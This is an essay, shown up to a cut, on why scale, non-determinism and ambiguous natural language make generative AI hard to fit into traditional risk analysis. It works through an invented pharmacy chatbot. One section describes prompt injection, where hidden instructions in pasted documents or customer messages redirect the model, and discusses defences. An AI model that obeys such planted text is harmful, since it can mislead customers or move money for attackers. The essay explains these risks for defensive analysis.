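# Why scale, speed, non-determinism and natural-language ambiguity make generative AI hard for traditional risk analysis

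## Three assumptions of risk analysis that generative AI strains

Risk analysis means working out in advance how a system could harm people, how severe and likely each harm would be, and what to do about it. Engineers developed its methods largely for aircraft, weapons, nuclear plants and chemical works. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code from patterns in its training data, and its best-known form is the chatbot that runs on a large language model. Companies that offer these chatbots to customers also have to analyse the risks, and three things make this difficult: the products change and spread faster than anyone can study them, the same request can produce different answers, and requests, rules and answers are all in ordinary language, whose meaning depends on context.

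*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, lists three common definitions of "risk": the possibility that an undesired event will occur, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the combination of the probability of a harm with its severity. Safety engineers use the third. They also distinguish a risk from a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to harm.

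### How a traditional analysis runs

Suppose an online pharmacy runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's language model. The chatbot holds 2 million conversations a month, answers questions about medicines and can issue refunds.

The analyst starts by defining the system's purpose, boundary, likely users and setting. The boundary takes some thought here because the pharmacy controls the chatbot's instructions and the refund tool, but not the model underneath. At this stage the organisation also decides how much risk it will tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and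 a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

Analysts then list the hazards. They brainstorm, read reports of incidents in similar systems, interview people who know the field, and record what they find in a risk register. One entry for the hypothetical pharmacy assistant would be "a customer holds a wrong dose instruction". This is a hazard but not yet a harm, since the customer may notice the mistake or check the packet.

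Each entry gets a rating for severity and a rating for likelihood, and many organisations combine the two in a grid, the risk matrix. The US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, contains a well-known one:

| Severity | A: Frequent | B: Probable | C: Occasional | D: Remote | E: Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
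| 2: Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| 3: Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4: Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

A further level, "Eliminated", covers hazards that the designers have removed altogether.

An overdose can kill, so the wrong dose instruction goes in the "Catastrophic" row. Say that the pharmacy judges a fatal overdose from this cause to be "Remote". The code is then 1D, and the matrix gives "Serious". Now the pharmacy tries to reduce the risk. It could let the assistant quote doses only from the approved leaflet and send every other dosing question to a human pharmacist. An overdose would be as bad as before, but less likely, and the analyst might move the entry down to "Improbable":

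| Hazard | Possible harm | Before controls | Controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer holds a wrong dose instruction | Overdose, possibly fatal | 1D, Serious | Doses only from the approved leaflet; other dosing questions go to a pharmacist | 1E, Medium |

The risk that remains after the controls is the residual risk, and someone with the proper authority must accept it. Under the American standard, as reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 accept risk and document*, a representative of the users must formally concur before anyone accepts a "Serious" or "High" risk. In the invented example, then, the choice between D and E determines whether that concurrence is required. Such ratings can be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight-hours. In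 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

### Four methods for finding what can go wrong

The matrix only sorts hazards that have already been identified. Analysts use more specialised methods to find hazards and trace their causes, and four of these methods matter for generative AI.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers divide a system into components, identify how each one can fail, and trace how that failure affects the rest of the system. For the hypothetical pharmacy assistant, one entry might be "refund tool sends the payment twice; pharmacy loses money".

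A fault tree is a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and, below it, the combinations of failures that could cause it. An overdose, for instance, might require both a wrong dose instruction and a customer who does not read the leaflet.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on the observation that accidents can happen even when no part has failed, because the parts interact unsafely. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the system as controllers with commands and feedback, identify the commands that would be unsafe, and work out what could cause them.

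Threat modelling, which comes from computer security, is a structured search for ways a system can be attacked or misused, or can go wrong. Ziosi and colleagues point out that writers on advanced AI sometimes use the term instead for the study of threats that the AI system poses to society.

### The system holds still long enough

The code 1E is useful only if the assistant that customers use is the same one the analyst studied. That is reasonable to assume of a bridge or a pump, but the hypothetical pharmacy assistant may change in an afternoon, when somebody edits its instructions, or overnight, when the supplier replaces the model.

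Microsoft, describing its own process for secure software development, writes that model updates, new tools and the changing behaviour of AI agents outpace traditional review, leaving less time for testing and for observing long-term effects. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that the capabilities of general-purpose systems develop faster than anyone's ability to assess their risks reliably. Both sources propose a remedy for the problem they describe, and neither measures how far assessment lags behind development.

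The older methods also allow for change. The American standard covers new hazards that mishap reports and user feedback reveal after a system enters service, and it requires a fresh acceptance of the revised risk. But this procedure only helps if each revision can be finished before the next change arrives.

Scale makes this worse in two ways. The first is volume of use, which turns rare failures into regular ones. At 2 million conversations a month, a failure that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 happens 20 times a month, so the analyst of the invented pharmacy assistant has to specify whether "Improbable" (the letter E) means per conversation or per month. Once the failure rate is known, the analyst can calculate how often to expect the failure. The second is the number and variety of uses. Customers will ask about a dose for a child or a dog, write in Polish, paste in a hospital letter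 and ask for a summary, or just want company at night. Variety is harder to handle because the list of hazards has gaps and nobody knows where they are.

Ziosi and colleagues emphasize variety. An analyst is supposed to start from the intended use, but companies adapt and reuse general-purpose models across many sectors, and the roles of supplier, producer and user overlap. They find little guidance on where to draw the boundary of a product that combines parts from several vendors, which is the invented pharmacy's situation.

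### A test result repeats

The letter in the matrix also has to be based on evidence, which for software comes mostly from tests. A conventional program that starts from the same state gives the same output for the same input. If the refund calculator returns the right sum for an order today, it will return the right sum for that order tomorrow. A language model may give different outputs for the same input.

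It produces text one small piece at a time. The pieces, which engineers call tokens, are words or parts of words. The software feeds the conversation so far into the model, and the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, a probability that this token comes next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. Suppose that after "take one tablet every" the model gives "eight" a probability of 0.97 and "two" a probability of 0.02 (both figures invented). Of a thousand customers whose answers reach that point in the same way, about twenty will read "two". A tester who runs the question ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it, because 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.82. And since every token becomes part of the input for the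 next, one bad draw affects the rest of the answer. (Operators can restrict or switch off the random draw, though other causes of variation remain.)

Risk analysts are used to random failures. Valves stick and bearings wear out at random, and engineers estimate how often from the records of similar parts. Leveson and Thomas explain that traditional analysis multiplies probabilities along a chain of events, which requires assuming that the events are random in a way that statistics can describe. They add that software and people do not satisfy that condition. A fault in a program is a systematic failure, a flaw in design or specification that recurs whenever its conditions recur.

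The invented pharmacy assistant's failures don't fit neatly into either the random or the systematic category. Its answers follow a probability distribution, so its failures look random and can be counted. But that distribution comes from the model's training and the pharmacy's instructions, so records of similar parts can't supply the failure rate. A design flaw that appears in only two conversations out of a hundred is still a design flaw. Trail of Bits' *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* makes roughly this complaint, arguing that methods from hardware safety assume random failures and so do little to uncover the design problems behind systematic ones.

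### Correct behaviour can be stated exactly

People can count wrong dose instructions only if they can recognise them. Leveson and Thomas's examples of typical engineering safety constraints include a minimum distance between aircraft and a maximum safe pressure in a deep-water well. Instruments can check both.

No instrument checks whether the invented pharmacy assistant has given a wrong dose instruction. If a customer asks, "Can I take another one?", the reply "Yes, after four hours" is right for one medicine and dangerous for another, and it may be right for an adult but wrong for the child the adult is asking about. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a February 2026 post on threat modelling, says that meaning can vary widely with language, context and culture. It also describes a consequence that has no parallel in older software, which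 treats what an outsider types as data. A language model receives the conversation and its operator's instructions as a single stream of text, so a sentence from a customer can work as a command.

Exact requirements were always something of an ideal. Leveson and Thomas describe the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs signalled touchdown. Engineers knew that the legs would also produce false signals as they unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software requirements. The software registered a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the ground, although no component had failed. In that case, the missing requirement could at least be identified afterwards. For the customer who wants to take another one, it is far from obvious that any list of requirements would be long enough.

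### Who makes the argument

*The Increasing Risks of Risk Assessment* (Johnson, 2018), presented to a symposium of safety engineers nearly five years before the release of ChatGPT, raised this concern about AI and non-determinism in safety-critical systems, particularly autonomous ones. Johnson argued that when a control application has to rely on its past training data to respond to a novel situation, it becomes hard to reason about either the probability or the consequences of an accident. This problem is distinct from the randomness of token sampling, because a system could give perfectly repeatable answers and still meet a situation for which its training had not prepared it. Johnson wanted to keep the foundations of risk assessment and described the paper as a struggle to do so.

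He also mentioned human reliability analysis, the branch of the field that deals with operators' mistakes. Risk analysts have coped with human pharmacists for decades, although pharmacists also answer differently on different days and work from rules in ordinary language. The comparison with the invented assistant is fair up to a point, but a tired pharmacist's error affects only that pharmacist's customers. All 2 million of the assistant's conversations run on the same model and instructions, so a single flaw affects everyone who asks the relevant question.

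Microsoft names non-determinism, instruction-following bias, and expansion through tools and memory as three characteristics that change threat modelling. These overlap only partly with the assumptions above. Instruction-following bias arises because developers train models to be helpful and compliant, which makes them easier to manipulate. Expansion through tools and memory lets a failure in one component spread to others. The invented pharmacy assistant has the last two weaknesses, since a customer might talk it into a refund and it has the tool to pay one. Microsoft's post also discusses varying meaning and massive scale, but separately from the three characteristics. Microsoft's guidance page *Complete AI threat modeling* repeats the three characteristics and adds human risks, such as overreliance on persuasive but wrong answers.

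No AI laboratory seems to have presented speed and scale, non-determinism and the ambiguity of language together as obstacles to risk analysis, though the search for such an account was limited. Microsoft's description of its secure development process comes closest. One sentence lists "linguistic nuances" among the things that non-deterministic outputs depend on, and a later paragraph separately discusses review that lags behind development. A document on the Bureau of Indian Standards server lists natural-language conversation, large-scale use and greater randomness together, but as features of generative AI, along with others such as cheap fine-tuning.

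Ziosi and colleagues go furthest in working through each stage of risk management for frontier AI, by which they mean general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. They argue that existing AI risk standards mostly address narrow systems with a single function, and that rapid technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus on what should replace them. They attribute some problems to this missing consensus, including the difficulty of designing tests that stay valid and reproducible while models keep improving. Other problems arise because frontier AI fits poorly with established risk management, which makes it hard to search for unknown risks in systems whose parts interact in complex ways. A third group consists of shortcomings in practice. For example, many developers' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and pay less systematic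 attention to how a customer has configured and deployed it. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from organisations not yet doing what older methods already recommend, rather than from the technology itself.

In their review of risk assessment techniques, Koessler and Schuett left out those designed for hardware reliability, and they doubt that fault trees alone can give much insight into catastrophic risks from AI. They still "strongly recommend" the risk matrix to AI companies, but they warn that none of the techniques they review will be sufficient. They also cite a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 98% of whom agreed that companies building the most advanced systems should assess the risks before deployment.

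## Stating what the system must not do when rules and requests are in ordinary language

Before an analyst can list hazards, someone has to write down what the system is for and what it must never do. Microsoft includes setting clear "never do" boundaries among the first three steps of threat modelling for AI. The hypothetical pharmacy assistant's purpose is easy to state, and a manager adds the obvious prohibition, "Do not give medical advice". The rule goes into the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions that the software places before every conversation. The analyst also uses the rule as the standard for judging the assistant's answers, so both the instruction and the standard depend on what its words mean.

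### How conventional software keeps its inputs in order

Before it had a chatbot, the invented pharmacy might have used a refund form that required an eight-digit order number, a numeric amount, and a reason chosen from a menu of six. These restrictions make up a grammar, a set of rules that separates valid inputs from invalid ones, and the form would reject anything invalid.

Testers then sort the inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike. On a £20 order, refunds of £5 and £6 belong to one class and a refund of £25 to another. One test from each class, plus a few at the edges (£0, £0.01, £20 and £20.01), can represent all the other amounts. The tester can justify this by checking that the code does nothing with the amount except compare it with the order total. A coverage measure records what share of the program's statements or branches the tests have run.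 Full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, but low coverage shows that much of it hasn't been tested.

None of the three tools works on free text. The chat box accepts any string, so it has no grammar. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^30 ten-word messages, and although most are gibberish, the assistant will answer those too. Code coverage is almost useless to the tester because a language model has no separate branch for dosing questions. "Hello" and a question about insulin go through much the same calculations with different numbers, so one greeting can exercise most of the code.

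Equivalence classes look more promising. A tester could group together all the ways of asking how many paracetamol tablets an adult may take in a day, and try a few of them. Those few represent the group only if the model treats the whole group alike, and nobody can confirm that by reading its billions of parameters.

That leaves sampling, and rare requirements need large samples. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, calculate how many outputs a developer must read to discover a requirement that the prompt has left out:

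N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − p)

Here s is the desired chance of discovery, and p is the product of three probabilities: that the requirement applies to a given conversation, that the answer breaks it, and that the reader notices. In the paper's example, a requirement applies to 20% of cases, the model breaks it half the time, and the reader always notices. Discovering the requirement with 95% probability then takes 29 outputs.

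Suppose that one in 500 of the invented pharmacy's conversations concerns a child under two, that half the answers in those conversations break a requirement about small children, and that a reader notices half of the violations. Then p is 0.0005, and the developer has to read about 6,000 conversations. Nobody can do this calculation in advance for a requirement that nobody has thought of.

### What a sentence can leave open

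Some ambiguity comes from words with several senses. For most adults in the UK, the question "What is the maximum dose of paracetamol?" has two correct answers, 1 gram at a time and 4 grams in 24 hours, because "dose" can mean a single amount or a daily total. An assistant that answers "4 grams" has stated nothing false, but a customer who reads this as the single dose could take four times the maximum amount at once.

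In other messages, it is unclear what a word refers to. A parent might write, "My son had his antibiotic and some ibuprofen, and then he was sick. Should I give it again?" Here "it" could mean either medicine or both, and the right answer may depend on which is meant.

Customers can also imply a request without stating it. A pharmacist told "I've used up my inhaler and the surgery is shut till Monday" would recognise a request for an emergency supply, and would probably ask whether the customer is short of breath now. But the message contains no question, so if the invented pharmacy has defined its assistant's purpose as "answering questions about medicines", it is unclear whether the message falls within that definition.

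Even when a request is clear, whether it is safe to answer can depend on who is asking. A nurse checking a prescription and a fifteen-year-old might both type "How much codeine can someone take in 24 hours?" The same accurate answer could be dangerous for the teenager, so an analyst can't classify it as safe or harmful from the text alone. The assistant can't settle the matter by asking who the user is, because the teenager could also type "I'm a nurse."

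Using more than one language adds further misunderstandings. A Spanish speaker who writes "estoy constipado" has a cold, not constipation, and the English word "once" on a label is also the Spanish word for eleven. Microsoft warns, without giving figures, that models perform differently across languages, dialects and cultural contexts, particularly where training data is scarce, and that these gaps matter even when nobody intends harm. The hypothetical pharmacy would need to run its safety tests in every language its customers use, because good results in English are weak evidence of good results in Polish.

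Customers also leave out facts that would settle the question. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups consulted a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and people in a fourth used whatever they would normally use. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group without an assigned chatbot.

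The researchers then read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Elsewhere they found two people who described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. A single pair can't show whether the small difference in wording or the random choice of tokens led to the different advice. The models are also old now, and the participants were acting out somebody else's illness. Still, even a better model would have to ask for the information that users leave out.

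### Rewording as a test of equivalence

Early studies found that a model's results can change greatly when only the wording or layout of a request changes, so the different ways of asking the same thing do not form a true equivalence class. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the formatting of prompts that included a few worked examples. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model, differed by up to 76 percentage points. The sensitivity persisted with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. A 2024 study by Cao and colleagues, reviewed in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing the separator between worked examples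 shifted accuracy by 30 points.

Some of this apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from bad marking. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flaw or Artifact?* that many studies scored answers by rigid rules, such as searching for an exact pattern, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and compared rigid scoring with scoring by another language model. For Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions, switching to language-model scoring cut the standard deviation of accuracy across templates from 0.28 to 0.005. They conclude that modern models are more robust to prompt wording than previously believed.

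That helps anyone comparing average scores, but it helps a safety analyst less. An average can stay almost constant while individual answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and a customer of the invented pharmacy asks only once, in one wording. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark. Only 73% of the questions kept the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. The share was 52% on a set of very hard science questions. The random draw of tokens does not explain these changes, because the researchers had switched it off.

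Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, offer a way to separate the two effects. Let Y be 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Over all questions and all rewordings, its variance splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt)

The first part arises because some questions are harder than others, and the second because rewording a question can change whether the model answers it correctly. Two models could both score 50% for these different reasons. One answers half the questions correctly and fails the rest, however they are worded, so all its variance is V(item). The other answers every question correctly in half the wordings, so all its variance is V(prompt). An analyst could list the first model's weak topics and block them, but the second model has no weak topics.

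In the experiments, V(prompt) accounted for up to half the variance of some models. This is an upper limit for the effect of wording, because each test ran only once and the figure includes ordinary randomness. The researchers also measured the worst drop in accuracy within each kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Typos, split words and similar damage lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 9.3 for GPT-5. Paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in other settings. The paraphrase results may understate the problem, since GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied up the language, which distracted people typing on a phone won't do.

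Benchmarks of this kind don't show whether people's answers would also change with the wording. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing five models with ten physicians on three yes-or-no decisions: whether a patient can manage at home, needs a visit, or needs a test or referral. The study rewrote the cases by changing or removing the patient's gender, or by making the language more colourful or more hesitant. GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate on the original cases, against 90.5% for the physicians, but colourful language reduced its accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

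A rewrite might, of course, have changed the medical facts. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same:

| Rater | Average change in accuracy after rewriting (points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians look steady in this table partly because the researchers selected cases on which they were steady. The important comparison is between the models. MedGemma was the steadiest model, though it was among the least accurate on the original cases, so accuracy on clearly worded questions is not a reliable way to choose a model that will cope with messy ones. All five models are older, and GPT-4o generated the rewrites, so the sizes of the drops are a poor guide to a current product. The method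 would work well for the invented pharmacy, which could ask its own pharmacists the same reworded questions.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Even a perfectly worded rule goes into the same model input as whatever customers type. Database programmers have long avoided a similar problem by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database stores or searches for the text but never runs it.

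A language model has no such separate channel. The software joins the system prompt, the leaflet it has looked up, the conversation so far and any pasted document into one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where the operator's instructions end and the customer's message begins, but the markers are also tokens. The model prioritizes the operator's instructions only because training has made it likely to do so.

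This can go wrong without an attacker. Suppose a customer of the invented pharmacy pastes in a hospital letter and asks for a summary. In the letter, a consultant tells the customer's own doctor, "Please increase to 10 mg daily". The assistant may pass this on as an instruction to the customer, or even treat it as an instruction about what to recommend. An attacker can cause the same confusion on purpose with a malicious document. *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*, a briefing by van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom based on interviews with 62 data and technology executives, gives the example of a hiring manager who copies text from a compromised template and unknowingly copies hidden instructions with it.

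An analyst would normally separate the pharmacy's rules from the customers' data, then examine the few places where data crosses that boundary. Here, every source of text can affect how the rules apply. Microsoft therefore treats the process that assembles the prompt as a security boundary, and recommends marking untrusted text and keeping it apart from the system's instructions. It presents these as controls for a model that may still misunderstand what it receives. A rule that "the assistant must not do X" therefore has to hold for any text in the conversation, including text that asks for X or claims that the rule has changed.

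### What the instructions leave out

A system prompt also leaves out most of what its writer wants. Yang and colleagues call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. To measure the effect, they collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products). They wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's requirements, and checked the outputs against all 20. Their automatic checkers agreed with a human reviewer 95.6% of the time.

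The models often met requirements that nobody had stated. In 41.1% of cases, they did so at least 98% of the time. For conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations, the share was 22.9%. This lower share is worrying for safety because a rule like "warn customers who are pregnant" is conditional. When the supplier moved to a newer version of the model, compliance also fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones.

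Stating every requirement is only a partial remedy, because compliance falls as the prompt includes more of them. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 followed a single requirement 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements in the prompt, compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but compliance with others fell without any obvious conflict. Yang and colleagues repeated the work on health advice and lesson planning and reported combined results. Across those two tasks, the models met only 25.1% of unstated requirements, and compliance with stated ones fell from 95.0% to 78.5% as the prompt grew from one requirement to 19.

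### Testing a published rulebook

AI companies have the same difficulty with far longer rules. OpenAI publishes a model specification, which details how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for the specification's weak points by finding requests on which models disagree.

Researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that put the two values in conflict. After filtering, they had over 300,000 scenarios. Twelve models from four companies answered each one. Another model scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and they used the standard deviation of those scores to measure disagreement. In more than 70,000 scenarios,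 most of the models diverged substantially.

Three models then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification. All five failed together in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios on which they disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues see these shared failures as a sign of faults in the rules, because when five quite different answers all fail, there may be no answer that complies. In one case, helping with a request broke safety rules, while refusing broke the rule to assume that users have good intentions.

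The judges also often disagreed. One flagged 48.1% of answers as problematic, while the other two each flagged about 36%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect), was 0.42, which is moderate. One dispute involved a rule very similar to the invented pharmacy's. A user had asked how a bank's loan algorithm weighs applicants and received a simplified example for educational purposes. One judge found nothing wrong with the answer, but another considered it financial advice without a disclaimer, and therefore a breach of the section headed "Avoid regulated advice".

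The researchers built the scenarios to force conflicts, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. The judges were also models, and some of their disagreement may be error, although the researchers checked and attribute most of it to different readings of the text. An analyst may find the method more useful than the numbers. The pharmacy could show its draft rules to several models and several pharmacists, and rewrite the sentences they interpret differently.

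### Rewriting "Do not give medical advice"

Taken literally, the invented pharmacy's rule might forbid the product. "Take this with food" is arguably medical advice, and answering such questions is what the assistant is for. The analyst can replace the rule with statements that a tester could check against a transcript:

| Statement | Ambiguity it removes | Ambiguity that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant must not name a condition that the customer may have, or tell anyone to start, stop or change a medicine. | The different senses of "medical advice" | Hints, such as "many people find ibuprofen better for this" |
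| 2. It may give a dose only by quoting the approved leaflet word for word, including the period that the figure covers. | Whether a figure counts as advice; single dose or daily total | Which leaflet applies, and which line of it |
| 3. Before it quotes a dose, the conversation must contain the product's name and strength and the age of the person taking it. If not, the assistant asks. | Most unclear references, such as "it" and "another one" | False answers; facts that nobody asked for, such as kidney disease |
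| 4. The same limits apply whatever job the customer claims to have. | Whether a claim to be a nurse changes the rules | Whether the leaflet's dose is safe information for this particular customer |
| 5. If a message mentions more than the leaflet's maximum, or a symptom on the emergency list, the reply must give the emergency number and offer a pharmacist. | Some implied requests for help | Signs that aren't on the list, such as "she's not herself since the tablets" |
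| 6. The assistant answers in English and Polish only, and passes other messages to a person. | How the rules apply in languages that nobody has tested | Messages that mix languages; cultural differences within one language |

In the first section, a customer asks, "Can I take another one?" and gets the reply, "Yes, after four hours". Under the original rule, two reasonable people could disagree about whether this is medical advice. Under statement 3, they only have to check whether the conversation includes a product, a strength and an age. If any of these is missing, the reply is a failure, even if four hours is correct.

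The statements differ in how much judgement they still require. A short program can check statement 2 by comparing the quotation with the leaflet. Statement 1 still needs a judge to decide when a hint amounts to telling someone to change a medicine, and judges will sometimes disagree. In statement 4, the pharmacy gives up on resolving the question of the nurse and accepts that the nurse will get a less useful answer. None of the six statements mentions a customer who asks about a dose for a dog.

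The original five words have grown into a paragraph, and the findings on long prompts suggest that including all of it in the system prompt could reduce compliance with parts of it. Yang and colleagues instead recommend testing the full set of requirements continuously, whether or not the prompt states them, and choosing which ones to state based on what the current model needs. Ordinary software can handle other requirements. For statement 2, it could insert the leaflet's text into the reply so that the model never has to write a dose.

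### The reply that language models handle ambiguity better

A defender of the invented pharmacy assistant could fairly object that older software handled ordinary language much worse. A simple search box finds no match for "paracetmol", and a menu of six refund reasons doesn't help a customer whose reason isn't listed. A language model can usually handle both. Several findings from the studies above support this objection. Models met many unstated requirements, Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than half a point when the wording was paraphrased, and GPT-4o matched physicians on cases in their original wording.

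This should mean fewer failures, and a risk analysis should account for that, but it doesn't give the analyst a specification. When the refund form rejects an input that doesn't fit, the customer sees the rejection and the logs record it. When a message has two meanings, the assistant may answer only one of them, and the transcript won't show that there was another. Asking the customer would help, but the model first has to detect the ambiguity. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study of AI agents that fix software, which found that follow-up questions improved the results but that detecting ambiguity in the instructions remained difficult.

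The same ability can also help with the analysis. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about a simple water heater, and found something useful in 64% of the replies and something incorrect in 59%. They suggest that an apparently wrong reply can still be valuable because it may expose an unstated assumption or an ambiguity in the system's description. They did not test that idea separately, and today's models would presumably make fewer mistakes about water heaters. The invented pharmacy could easily try this approach by giving a model its six statements, asking for conversations that satisfy all of them but still end in an overdose, and having a pharmacist read the results.

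## Finding the hazards and choosing a method

The six statements that replaced "Do not give medical advice" cover only dangers that somebody at the invented pharmacy had thought of. To find the others, the analyst can use FMEA, fault trees, STPA or threat modelling, or two further methods, red teaming and probabilistic risk assessment. In red teaming, people or other models try to make a system misbehave. Probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear and aerospace industries use, traces the chains of events that could end in an accident and estimates how likely and how severe each one is.

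| Method | What it needs | What it yields | What hurts it most in a generative system |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A list of parts, each with a stated function | Ways each part can fail, and the effects | Ambiguity: the model's function has no exact statement, so its entry shrinks to "gives a wrong answer" |
| Fault tree | One unwanted event, and causes with known failure rates | Combinations of causes that produce the event | Non-determinism: no records of similar parts supply the rates |
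| STPA | A list of losses, and a map of who or what controls what | Unsafe commands, and constraints to prevent them | Speed: each new tool or model can change the map |
| Threat modelling | A map of valuable things, entry points and data flows | Routes for attack or misuse, and defences | Ambiguity: any text can work as a command |
| Red teaming | A working system and inventive testers | Real examples of bad behaviour | Non-determinism: an attack that fails today may work tomorrow |
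| Probabilistic risk assessment | Test results, a system description and expert judgement | Paths to harm, with likelihood and severity | Speed: the evidence describes an older version |

Trials of all six on the same generative product are hard to find, so the last column rests on how each method works.

### Random and systematic failures

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) is the source of Trail of Bits' complaint about hardware methods, mentioned in the first section. The complaint is that FMEA and fault trees assume random failures, while software fails systematically. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two threads wrongly access the same variable, and which only a design change can remove. Analyzing a system's parts one at a time also misses failures that arise from interactions between them.

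Khlaaf thinks machine learning makes risk analysis even harder, because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but can't divide a neural network into similar parts.

Sampling makes a model's mistakes look random, but software bugs such as race conditions also appear only in some runs, depending on timing. Checking whether the remedies for random failure work on a model would test the argument better.

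Suppose the hypothetical pharmacy assistant has two flaws, each with a failure rate of one in 1,000. It looks up an outdated leaflet for one brand of eye drops, so it gives a wrong answer whenever those drops come up, which is in one dosing conversation in 1,000. The model also writes the wrong interval between doses in one run in 1,000, whatever the medicine. Engineers protect against a sticking valve by fitting a second one, and the pharmacy could likewise run every question twice and send any disagreement to a pharmacist. This would not catch the eye-drop error, because both runs use the same outdated leaflet. It would catch most wrong intervals, because both runs would contain one only about once in a million questions if the errors are independent.

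So repetition does help against some systematic flaws in a language model, which Khlaaf's division doesn't lead one to expect. The benefit is smaller when the model strongly favours the wrong answer. If a certain wording produces the mistake in 60% of runs, the second run will often repeat it. Khlaaf is right about where the causes lie, then, even though an analyst can count the failures of a fixed version. (Whether such counts give a usable likelihood is a separate problem.)

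Multiplying the probabilities in a fault tree can also understate the risk, because one failure can make another more likely. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a wrong dose and one customer in five doesn't read the leaflet. Multiplying the two gives one unprotected customer in 50,000. But an answer that begins "The leaflet says" gives people a reason not to check. If four in five of the customers given a wrong dose skip the leaflet, the figure is one in 12,500. The tree is still useful for showing which failures have to happen together, provided that nobody relies on the multiplied figure.

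FMEA is also still useful for the pharmacy's refund tool and leaflet database, because they are ordinary software with stated functions and an engineer can go through them part by part. Khlaaf argues that FMEA belongs inside a broader analysis of the whole system's behaviour.

### An STPA of the pharmacy assistant

STPA is one candidate for that broader analysis. In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Schulker (2024) proposed it for a system that would answer questions about military planning orders, each over 100 pages long. Schulker's reason was that STPA suits combinations of hardware, software and people.

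For the invented pharmacy, the analyst starts with the losses. L1 is death or injury, to a customer or to someone in the customer's care. L2 is loss of money. The hazards that could lead to them include:

- H1: a customer holds a wrong dose instruction (L1).
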